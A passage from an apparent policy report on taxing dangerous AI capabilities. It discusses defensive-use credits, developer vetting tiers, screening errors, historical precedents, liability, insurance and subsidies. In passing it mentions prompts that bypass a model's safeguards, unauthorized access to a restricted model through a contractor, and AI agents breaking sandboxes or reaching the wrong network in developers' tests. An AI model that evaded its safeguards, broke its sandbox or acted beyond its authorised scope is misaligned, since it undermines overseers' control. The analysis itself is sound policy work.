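The credit can also reward useless work. In this example, another million defensive queries would raise the share from 30 to about 30.7 percent and the credit by about $693,000, or 69 cents a query. If each query costs the developer 50 cents to run, the developer could profit by scanning the same code repeatedly. But the credit would also encourage the developer to scan volunteers' projects for free, which is useful. To keep that incentive without rewarding repeated scans, the law might count each version of a program only once.

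The percentage credited for defensive use also depends on what counts as one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells widely, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it restricts, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Suppose Mythos had 20 units of taxed use, all by verified defenders, and Fable had 80, all by other users. A developer that could register them separately would claim a full credit on Mythos, while a tax office that treated them as one model would allow a 20 percent credit on their combined use.

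The credit's main benefit is that it can stop a developer from dropping a skill that defenders need. In the earlier example, pathogen work brought in $3 million of profit but added $10 million to the tax bill. If verified laboratories accounted for more than 70 percent of that work, the credit would exceed $7 million and keeping the skill would be profitable again. The hazard would also remain, because the credit doesn't stop anyone else from using the skill.

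### The vetting that already exists

A tax office wouldn't need a new way to identify defenders, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers of cyber models, already vet them. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, it divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, as described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

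| Tier | Main work it allows | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Confirming and ranking flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
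| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, use of special cyber models | Organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2. Individuals need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer them in two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, sets stricter requirements for those who want to write exploits. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a year in business, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide these cases in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.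 Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They get limited benefits in return. Blue approval reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Sol and every version of Astra, OpenAI's strongest general line. Even Red approval doesn't give access to GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Organisations need separate approval to use that model.

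Governments have begun to get their own access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic had put Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service for the US public sector, where security teams can use it once they pass the Cyber Verification Program and some further checks.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers who write exploits to prove that flaws are serious can't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for the tier that allows this work. Firms that want to sell a product in which customers type their own requests to the model can't apply either. Anthropic doesn't yet accept such applications, and OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products.

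Some organisations may fail vetting for reasons they can't change. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed grounds for refusal that included the risk of someone diverting the capability or compelling an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns for a company deciding whom to trust with an exploit-writing model. But a hospital in a country with an intrusive government needs to patch its network as much as any other hospital, and a tax exemption that copied the list could leave that hospital paying the tax.

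Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5. Biologists who want to use Mythos need approval through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Exempting the user probably suits biology better than the other designs. Evidence for a refund could take years to arrive because vaccines take years to develop, whereas a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens already has a licence, an address and a safety officer to check.

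### What is known about errors

Neither company's guide for applicants gives the share of legitimate applicants the company refuses or the share of malicious ones it approves. The limited evidence available is about blocked requests, and it suggests that legitimate users have lost a lot.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of testing how often the company's models answered advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent for a Blue user. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red users, answered 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor.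 So until August, a researcher who had passed OpenAI's strictest check could still expect the model to refuse about four in ten such requests.

The requests were deliberately extreme, so they are weak evidence about routine code review, which OpenAI designed Blue for. For advanced work, though, Blue approval made almost no difference. Some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

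In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, most of the old cybersecurity blocks stopped little or no misuse. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It also warns that even approved users will still have some requests wrongly refused.

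### Screening 10,000 applicants

Attackers are rare among applicants, so even a good check rejects far more legitimate people than malicious ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the check passes 5 percent of them and rejects 15 percent of the legitimate applicants. It admits 1 attacker and rejects 19, but it also rejects 1,497 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants.

The check reduced the proportion of malicious people from one in 500 applicants to one in 8,484 approved users, but almost 99 percent of the people it refused were not malicious.

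A stricter check might pass 1 percent of malicious applicants and refuse 40 percent of legitimate ones. On average, it would admit 0.2 attackers and turn away 3,992 legitimate users, which is 0.8 fewer attackers and 2,495 more wrong refusals than under the first check. If an admitted attacker does $10 million of harm, the stricter check is worth it only when a wrong refusal costs society less than about $3,200.

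Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps both legitimate users and attackers. If each attempt were independent, a second try would cut the number of wrongly refused users from 1,497 to about 225 and raise the number of admitted attackers from one to about two, which seems worthwhile. But legitimate users mostly get in after a try or two, whereas an attacker with time and false papers can keep applying, and after ten attempts about eight of the 20 attackers would have got in. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a reviewer who has caught a false document will look harder at the next one, but a limit of two or three attempts would still be sensible.

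Mistakes about who is a defender do much less harm when they decide a tax exemption than when they decide access to a restricted model. If the tax were $400 a year each, the 1,497 defenders wrongly refused an exemption would pay about $600,000 a year in total and carry on working, and the attacker wrongly granted one would save $400. If the same mistakes decided access, those defenders couldn't do the work at all, and the attacker would have a model that writes exploits.

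A tax office can therefore grant exemptions much more freely than a developer can lift safeguards. It might exempt anyone with a verified identity and a plausible security job, and leave the developer to decide whose safeguards to lift. Exempting exactly the people whom Anthropic and OpenAI have approved would save money, but the developers' caution about exploits would then also determine who pays tax on ordinary patching. The broader exemption would do little harm, since the tax probably wouldn't have deterred the most dangerous of the attackers who wrongly receive it.

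### Denatured alcohol

The US faced a similar problem with alcohol in the nineteenth century. The excise was meant for drink, but it also fell on alcohol that factories used to make varnish, hats and chemicals. By 1906 the tax was $1.10 per proof gallon, or about $2 on a gallon of nearly pure alcohol, several times what the alcohol cost to make.

Congress first tried refunds, in an 1894 law that let manufacturers reclaim the tax on alcohol they used "in the arts", under regulations the Treasury was to write. The Treasury never wrote them, because Congress hadn't given it money to inspect the factories. Congress repealed the refund in 1896. A hat maker named Dunlap, who had used alcohol to dissolve the shellac that stiffened his hats, sued for his refund, and in 1899 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no right to it without the regulations.

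In 1906 Congress instead exempted alcohol from tax if producers first mixed in something that made it unfit to drink, while a government officer watched. The usual recipe for general sale was ten parts of poisonous wood alcohol and half a part of benzine to 100 parts of ordinary alcohol. Some manufacturers couldn't use such a crude mixture, so the government allowed milder recipes for firms that held a permit and posted a bond. The exemption thus depended on the product alone unless the product was easier to misuse, in which case the government also vetted the user.

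This worked reasonably well while drinking alcohol was legal. Anyone who purified denatured alcohol and sold it as whiskey could save at most the tax, and customers could buy real whiskey in any saloon. Prohibition raised the reward in 1920 by making alcohol for drinking illegal and expensive, and untaxed industrial alcohol was the largest supply in the country. Some bootleggers hired chemists to distil out the poisons, and others set up sham perfume and hair-tonic companies to get permits for the milder recipes.

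The Treasury responded around the start of 1927 by requiring recipes that were harder to reverse, some of which contained more wood alcohol, a poison. Bootleggers didn't always remove it, and people kept drinking. In Slate in 2010, the journalist Deborah Blum cited estimates that the programme had killed at least 10,000 people by the end of Prohibition. Such estimates are hard to check because bootleg liquor also contained other poisons.

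The reward for undoing the alteration was larger than its designers had expected, and the same could happen with a restricted AI product. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 currently have the same standard price, so nobody has a financial reason to turn one into the other. If a law taxed Mythos and exempted Fable because its safeguards block exploits, customers could save money by finding prompts that bypass those safeguards. Attackers already have a stronger reason to look for such prompts, because they can't buy Mythos at all.

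Tools that output only a patch are harder to abuse in this way, but attackers can work backwards from the patch to find the flaw, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Cybersecurity has its own precedent for exemptions based on purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 governments, including the US and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and technology for developing such software. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

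The definition classified software by what it did, covering programs that avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. Spyware does that, and so does the exploit a researcher writes to show a software company a hole in its product. The members had exempted some common tools, such as debuggers, but not the exchange of exploit details between researchers.

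The US Commerce Department's version, proposed in May 2015, would have required a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence before explaining it to the company's engineers, and a multinational firm might have needed one to share details of an attack with its own staff abroad. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws to manufacturers, because the rules were difficult to comply with.

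The control also didn't reliably stop the companies it was aimed at. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware firm, a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked emails exposed the firm's customers.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the US went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security researchers advising its delegation. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the control on software to exclude ordinary update tools. The US brought its rules into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. The rules allow many exports of security tools without a licence, unless the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use them to break into a system without its owner's permission.

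The 2017 wording is useful for a tax because it doesn't require anyone to judge the researcher's intent. It defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it. A tax office could use the same test and exempt the search for a flaw if the finding goes to the program's maintainer. But a tax office applying it wouldn't know what else the finder did. Someone who finds ten flaws, reports nine and sells the tenth would still have 90 percent of the tax refunded. Penetration tests whose findings stay within the client's company would need a separate rule.

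Researchers could put up with a bad export rule for some of those eight years because the US hadn't adopted it, but a tax would start costing them money on the first day.

### Relabelling and stolen accounts

A developer that earns credit for defensive use has a reason to label more uses defensive. Programmers constantly ask models to check code for mistakes, and any mistake might be a security flaw. If the developer in the apportionment example relabelled enough of this work to raise the verified share from 30 to 60 percent, its credit would double to $60 million, though no one would be safer.

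Random audits should catch much of this. A sample of 1,000 sessions would measure a 30 percent share to within about three percentage points, or $3 million of the credit, and the audit would cost far less than $3 million. The auditor would have to read the sessions, though. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it keep their data for monitoring, but some organisations are exempt. A tax office could refuse credit for any session it can't sample. That would be fair to the taxpayer, but a hospital with good reasons for secrecy would lose the credit.

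An attacker who can steal an approved user's account may not bother to apply. From 15 December, Anthropic will require every member to use phishing-resistant sign-in. It will also stop Defense Access users from relying on API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model, because thieves can copy them. These measures are stricter than those most tax offices impose on taxpayers, and they should stop the most common kinds of theft.

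Vetting defenders wouldn't have prevented the first known case of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, because the people involved got in through a supplier and didn't have to pass as defenders. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined his access with a guess about where the model was, based on information from an earlier leak. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of damage to its core systems.

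A stolen tax-exempt account matters little, since the thief wouldn't have paid the tax anyway, but it is a serious problem if the account also has reduced safeguards.

### Large firms and approved insiders

Large firms would find any of these exemptions easier to get. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a company's own testers can use the relevant part of its annual report, a formal security certificate, or a bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for bugs for at least a year to prove that it has a security programme. They also need company-controlled devices and background checks. A bank already has all of this. If meeting the conditions cost a smaller firm $50,000 and the tax was 25 percent, the exemption would save the firm money only if it spent more than $200,000 on taxed use while the approval lasted.

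The exemption could then widen the gap the tax had already opened, because the bank would pay nothing and its smaller competitor would pay in full. The easiest remedy is to require only a light check for ordinary defence and keep the expensive conditions for work that could do the most harm. Anthropic's Defense tier is a fair model, since a volunteer with a passport and a paid plan can qualify. A refund would also have to be made easier for small users, such as through monthly payments or a short form for claims below a few hundred dollars.

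Vetting also can't do much about people who pass it honestly and cause harm later. A tester at an approved firm may sell what he finds, or a careless one may release an AI agent on the wrong network, as happened during the developers' own tests. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the 40 or so companies Anthropic had chosen, and that a leak was bound to happen. He also claimed, without evidence, that China must already have it, but his point about numbers is sound. If each of 3,000 people had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the model or losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 26 percent, compared with under 1 percent for a team of 75.

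This is why the caps on users matter, and why an exemption should name the people it covers. It is also a reason to prefer the altered product, because an employee who can see only finished patches has less to sell than one who can ask the model anything.

### Should defenders get more than an exemption?

An exemption removes the tax on defensive use, but it doesn't reward defenders for protecting other people. In the earlier cybersecurity example, the best single tax, $0.70 a use, left society $24.50 better off. If the tax office could identify and exempt every defender, the best tax on everyone else would rise to 150/60 = $2.50, because the tax would no longer discourage anyone from patching. Society would then be $187.50 better off. Paying defenders $2 a use, which is what each use is worth to outsiders, would add another $80.

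Suppose a fifth of the attackers pass as defenders. The best tax on the remaining users falls to about $2.03, and the gain from the tax and exemption falls to $122, a loss of about a third. The subsidy loses a larger share of its gain, since it now pays some attackers to attack more. The best subsidy rate drops from $2 to about $1.22, and the gain from $80 to about $30. A subsidy therefore needs more reliable vetting than an exemption.

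Developers already pay for some defensive work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects regular scans at no charge. A credit costs the developer less than its list price, because the developer pays only for the computing behind it, and the credit may win a customer. Still, part of any public subsidy would pay for scans that developers would have funded anyway. For example, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, according to TechCrunch, or about $1,270 each. A 25 percent tax would have added $300,000. An exemption would have removed that tax, but a subsidy might have refunded OpenAI for a project it had chosen to do at its own expense.

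If the government wants to go beyond an exemption and subsidise defensive work, it should pay the extra only when a maintainer accepts a fix. A subsidy per flaw would reward finding flaws even if they were minor or never fixed. Members of Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk, but Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Under a subsidy tied to fixes, a defender who had paid $125 in tax could, for instance, get it back by showing that the scan was defensive, and receive another $125 if the scan led to an accepted patch. The second payment would require a check that the flaw existed before the defender began working on the project, since someone who can write code for a project can also plant a bug in it.

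## Would liability, licensing or subsidies protect beneficial work better than a tax?

Liability would protect most beneficial work better than a tax, because a developer pays only when its model causes harm. It works badly for catastrophes, since no company can pay for the damage from a pandemic. Licensing works better for those, but a regulator that refuses a licence takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Subsidies for patches and vaccines do the most for beneficial work, but they give developers no reason to make their models less dangerous, which is the argument for pairing them with a tax.

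### Paying for harm after it happens

Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, uses the example of oil tankers. A tax on each tonne of oil shipped is the same for a ship with a strong hull as for one with a weak hull, because the state can't write every relevant detail into the tax. Under strict liability, the owner pays for a spill whether or not anyone was careless, so the owner of the weaker ship expects to pay more. The government also has to measure only the spills that happen, rather than each ship's risk of a spill.

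Liability fails when victims don't sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm or have lost too little to bother. If each use does expected harm y and the chance of a suit is p, the company behaves as if the harm were only p × y.

Suppose two companies sell access to equally capable cyber models. Each use does an average of $2 of harm at the company that checks its customers and $10 at the one that doesn't. For both companies, the first use is worth $12 more than it costs, and this surplus falls by $1 with each additional million uses a year. Ideally, the careful company would sell 10 million uses a year and the careless one 2 million.

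With a tax of $6 a use, equal to the average harm, each company sells 6 million uses, and society loses $16 million a year compared with the ideal. If victims sue half the time, liability costs the careful company $1 a use and the careless one $5. The careful company then sells 11 million uses and the careless one 7 million, and the loss is $13 million. Liability does better than the tax once the chance of a suit passes about 45 percent.

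Liability plus a $3 tax does better than either alone, with a loss of $4 million. Shavell similarly finds that, in general, companies that lose a suit should pay for the whole harm, and a tax should make up only for the suits nobody brings. Liability also rewards a developer for blocking criminals, which a tax on test scores doesn't.

Shavell thinks taxes suit air pollution, where a tonne does much the same harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove the source. He thinks liability suits most accidents, such as oil spills. AI misuse is difficult for both approaches, because harm varies enormously between users and tracing an attack to the model that helped may be as hard as tracing smog to its source. Records kept by a developer that hosts its model could help, but fear of suits might lead it to keep fewer, which would make misuse harder to catch.

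### A strict-liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Casualties and property damage can be added up over 12 months to reach these thresholds. A developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use a contract to shift the damages to its customers.

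The bill imposes no charge on harmless use. It exempts universities, end users and companies that build products on someone else's model, and it does not cover models that do a single well-defined task. A vaccine-design tool that would shut down under a flat possession tax could therefore keep operating under the bill.

For open-weight models, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by versions other people had altered. This gives developers a better incentive than a tax on scores, because shallow unlearning wouldn't protect them much if someone reversed it a month later and used the restored model in an attack. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes liability as a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

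But liability, like a capability tax, rewards a developer even if attackers switch to a rival's model. The bill also does little about ordinary crime. If a gang used a model to steal $5 million from small businesses, the developer would not be liable under the bill unless its total for the year passed one of the thresholds. Victims could still sue under existing law, but they would usually have to prove negligence or a defect.

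Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from suits over critical harms if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. This would reduce the pressure to withhold models from defenders, but developers that had published the required reports would also have less to gain from reducing hazards further.

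### When the damages are larger than the company

Suppose a developer earns $30 million a year from biology work on its model, and the resulting vaccines and treatments are worth another $200 million to outsiders. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Assume nobody could start one with another model. Net of that harm, society gains $130 million a year from the work.

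A developer that could pay any damages would remove its model's biology capabilities, because it would expect to pay $100 million in damages and earn $30 million. Strict liability charges the developer for the harm but doesn't compensate it for the vaccines. Liability can therefore discourage beneficial work even though vaccine laboratories aren't charged.

Now suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $5 million a year and keeps selling. Continuing to sell happens to be the right decision, but the developer also has too little reason to be careful. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of an epidemic would save the public $50 million a year and the developer $2.5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

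Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest, with each one's share depending on how risky it is. If five other companies each had $50 billion, together they would expect to pay $25 million a year in the biology example. The safeguard would save them $12.5 million, so they would gain by paying for it themselves.

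Friedman hopes companies will watch one another and share safety tools for this reason. But the other five would save twice as much, $25 million, if the developer dropped biology altogether, and they earn nothing from its vaccines. They might therefore press the developer to withhold even beneficial uses rather than improve its safeguards.

Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI. Under such a formula, a developer that permanently removed a dangerous skill would owe the same share as before. Friedman acknowledges that companies might take more risks if others shared the cost. His simplest remedy is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, though he worries that this could destroy a company whose safety work the world needs.

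US nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. They must jointly cover more than $10 billion of damage beyond what each one's insurance pays, according to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). They don't have to set the money aside beforehand, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

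Insurance can cover damages that a developer can't afford, and an insurer has its own reasons to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurers' efforts could outweigh that effect for AI catastrophes, but probably not without a law requiring developers to buy cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from such a law.

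Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, so insurance would do little to help them pay for larger damages. He expects most of the benefit to come from correcting other problems, such as overconfident founders and a race that leaves too little for safety research. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are two of the more likely forms of AI catastrophe.

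His preferred law would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage the main developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. It would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns and that covers nobody else.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors instead. They would put up a sum, collect a yearly payment from developers and lose their money if a specified AI disaster happened. Developers that scored well on an independent safety index would pay less, which could reward safeguards as well as capability removal. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and those payments equaled 10 to 14 percent of the money investors put up, the scheme would start with roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is at most half the property damage needed to trigger the Future of Life Institute's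 bill.

An insurer gains nothing from the vaccines a model helps to make. If it can't tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme, the easiest option is to exclude pathogen work from its cover or charge high premiums for it. A good insurer would try to learn the difference to win customers, but with only a handful of developers to insure, it may never see enough claims to learn much.

### Putting a price on dangerous pathogen research

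Economists' arguments about insurance were tested in biology, at least on paper. In 2012 scientists published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits. The study quantified the chance of an accident but could describe the benefits only in words.

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) suggests pricing only an experiment's risk. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage, and a funder would treat that sum as part of the experiment's cost. Scientists would still decide whether the experiment was worth the full price. The laboratory would pay either a premium for compulsory insurance or a charge to a public body.

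A biodefense laboratory would then have a financial reason to look for safer methods. Suppose an experiment costs $2 million and has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic. The charge is $1 million. Using a weakened virus would cost an extra $200,000 but cut the risk tenfold, which would reduce the charge to $100,000. The laboratory's total cost would fall from $3 million to $2.3 million. It couldn't lower a capability tax in this way, because that tax depends on the score of a model someone else built.

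The charge would still reduce research if budgets stayed the same. A $30 million budget that used to pay for 15 of these experiments would now pay for 13, even with the safer method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommended more government funding for the life sciences to make up the difference. The extra money has to go to research in general, because if the government refunded each laboratory's own charge, the weakened virus would cost a laboratory $200,000 more without saving it any money on the charge.

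Insurance suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party was negligent, and much of the cost fell on farmers, consumers and the government. Strict liability would deal with that because it doesn't require proof of negligence. But if a terrorist used information from a published paper, a court might spend years deciding whether its authors were responsible. Farquhar and colleagues warn that unclear liability could discourage valuable research.

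A public charge doesn't require proof of who caused a harm, so it can also cover misuse. But it depends on an official estimate that laboratories and politicians have reasons to influence. Both versions could lead laboratories to hide accidents if reporting one raised what they pay, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases.

Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, goes further and would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it. That would make insurers a licensing authority. They might refuse cover because a project is too dangerous, but they might also refuse because a dozen laboratories are too small a market to repay the cost of modelling the risk. The second reason has nothing to do with whether the research should go ahead.

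### Approval after a limited trial

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell names four factors that determine whether it is better to let victims sue after an accident or to regulate beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a biological catastrophe, the factors of ability to pay and likelihood of a lawsuit favour regulation. The knowledge factor is less clear, since a developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does.

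A developer may also misjudge how much harm its model will do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer that expects less harm than the rest of society does and keeps its expectations private. In their two-period analysis, the developer can either release its product to everyone at once, or release it to a limited number of people in the first period and use the results to decide whether to release it in the second.

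Liability and a tax on realised harm both fail when a developer is too optimistic about the risk, because the developer expects to pay too little. Suppose society puts the chance of $10 billion of harm at 1 in 100, so the expected harm is $100 million, while the developer puts it at 1 in 1,000 and expects to pay $10 million. If release would earn $50 million, the developer goes ahead, although by society's estimate the expected harm is twice the gain.

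A tax on expected harm avoids this problem, because the regulator sets it from its own estimate and collects it before any harm occurs. It can work well in the second period, when the regulator charges nothing if release looks beneficial and takes all the revenue if it doesn't. In the first period, though, an optimistic developer wants more people in the trial than is best for society, because it thinks the trial will probably clear the product and so values the information more. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimists more heavily, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

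In the model, the best number of people in a trial is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the number of potential users, and κ is the number who would have to take part to reveal the harm for certain. A smaller trial reveals it with probability (n/κ)^α, so α sets how quickly the chance of learning rises as the trial grows. Λ compares the expected benefit of learning with the cost of exposing one more person.

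If N = 1 million, κ = 10,000, α = 1/2 and society's value for Λ is 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 people and a 50 percent chance of revealing the harm. A more optimistic developer, whose Λ is 0.016, would choose 6,400. A regulator that caps the trial at 2,500 gets the right size without knowing what the developer believes, because every optimistic developer would want at least that many people. The regulator then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this approach reaches the best outcome in their model, even when the developer can't pay for all the harm.

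The finding that approval works better than taxation applies only to taxes that charge the same amount for every user. In the same analysis, a tax that confiscates a developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from the right choice works as well as approval. In practice, such a tax would function as a licence.

More importantly for dual use, the model doesn't distinguish between good and bad users. All households are identical, and each new user adds the same expected harm. The regulator therefore never has to consider whether a rule removes more defenders than attackers, or whether a vaccine laboratory's use makes other people safer. The regulator can also end the harm by withdrawing the product, which isn't possible with an open-weight AI model.

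When a model has both beneficial and harmful uses, who takes part in a trial matters as much as how many people do. If they are mostly defenders, as in Project Glasswing, the trial gives them a head start. But honest defenders won't show what criminals would do with the model. Hired attackers can show some of it, and Guerreiro and colleagues count their work as part of a trial.

Licensing could reward real reductions in hazard better than a tax on scores if the regulator examined safeguards, security against theft and how long removed capabilities stay removed. But a laboratory that is refused a licence cannot proceed by paying, as it could under a tax, and a developer that meets the standard has no financial reason to exceed it until it changes.

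### Adding a subsidy to the tax

The developer in the earlier example earns $30 million from biology. A $100 million capability tax would make it drop the work, and society would lose the $130 million net benefit. Even if adopting the $10 million safeguard cut the tax to $50 million, the developer would still lose $30 million a year on biology.

A subsidy alone doesn't help much. If the government paid laboratories to develop countermeasures, and this brought the developer another $40 million in fees, the developer would keep selling as before and have no more reason to buy the safeguard.

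With both, the developer earns $70 million, pays $50 million in tax and $10 million for the safeguard, and keeps $10 million. Without the safeguard it would lose $30 million. So it keeps the skill and reduces the danger, and society's net benefit rises from $130 million to $170 million. This works only because the tax falls when the hazard does. If the tax depended on the score alone, buying the safeguard wouldn't lower the developer's bill, and $40 million in extra fees wouldn't be enough to keep the work going.

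In cybersecurity, the pair's value depends on how many attacks the tax deters. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, half of them find an unpatched flaw, and each success does $1 million of damage. Patching another 10 percentage points of the flaws takes $4 million of work. A tax alone leads defenders to patch 10 points less and costs other users $2 million in lost benefits. A subsidy for writing patches leads defenders to patch 10 points more, and under the pair it is generous enough to cover their tax too. Adding up damage, changes in patching work and other users' losses gives the cost to society, in millions of dollars:

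| Situation | No policy | Tax alone | Subsidy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax deters 10 attacks | 50 | 52 | 44 | 42 |
| The tax deters 2 attacks | 50 | 56.8 | 44 | 45.2 |
| The tax deters 10 attacks, but maintainers can't review more patches | 50 | 43 | 54 | 51 |

Combining the tax and the subsidy is best when attackers respond to the tax and maintainers can use the extra patches. If few attackers respond, perhaps because they have a free model, the subsidy alone is better. If maintainers are already at their limit, half the flaws stay open under every policy, and the subsidy pays for patches that nobody has time to review. In that case, paying maintainers for their review time would make more sense.

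Better patching also makes the tax less useful. With 40 percent of flaws unpatched, each deterred attack saves $400,000 on average, so the tax has to deter more than five attacks to justify the $2 million that other users lose. If only 20 percent were unpatched, it would have to deter more than ten.

A tax has an advantage over liability because the developer pays it before anyone gets hurt. A developer with $50 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion epidemic, but it might be able to pay a tax of $100 million every year, and it could reduce that tax by making its model safer. Shavell notes that a company can often pay a tax on expected harm in full even when it couldn't pay for the harm itself.

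A tax is charged before any harm occurs, so someone has to estimate the risk. If the true chance of an epidemic were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a $100 million tax would be ten times too high and might end useful biology work. Liability doesn't require the government to make this estimate, so it makes sense to rely on it up to the value of the developer's assets. In this example, the developer would be liable for the first $50 billion, and the tax would cover only the expected harm beyond that, or $95 million a year. For ordinary cybercrime, where a large developer could pay the damages, the tax would have to cover only the harm for which victims don't sue.
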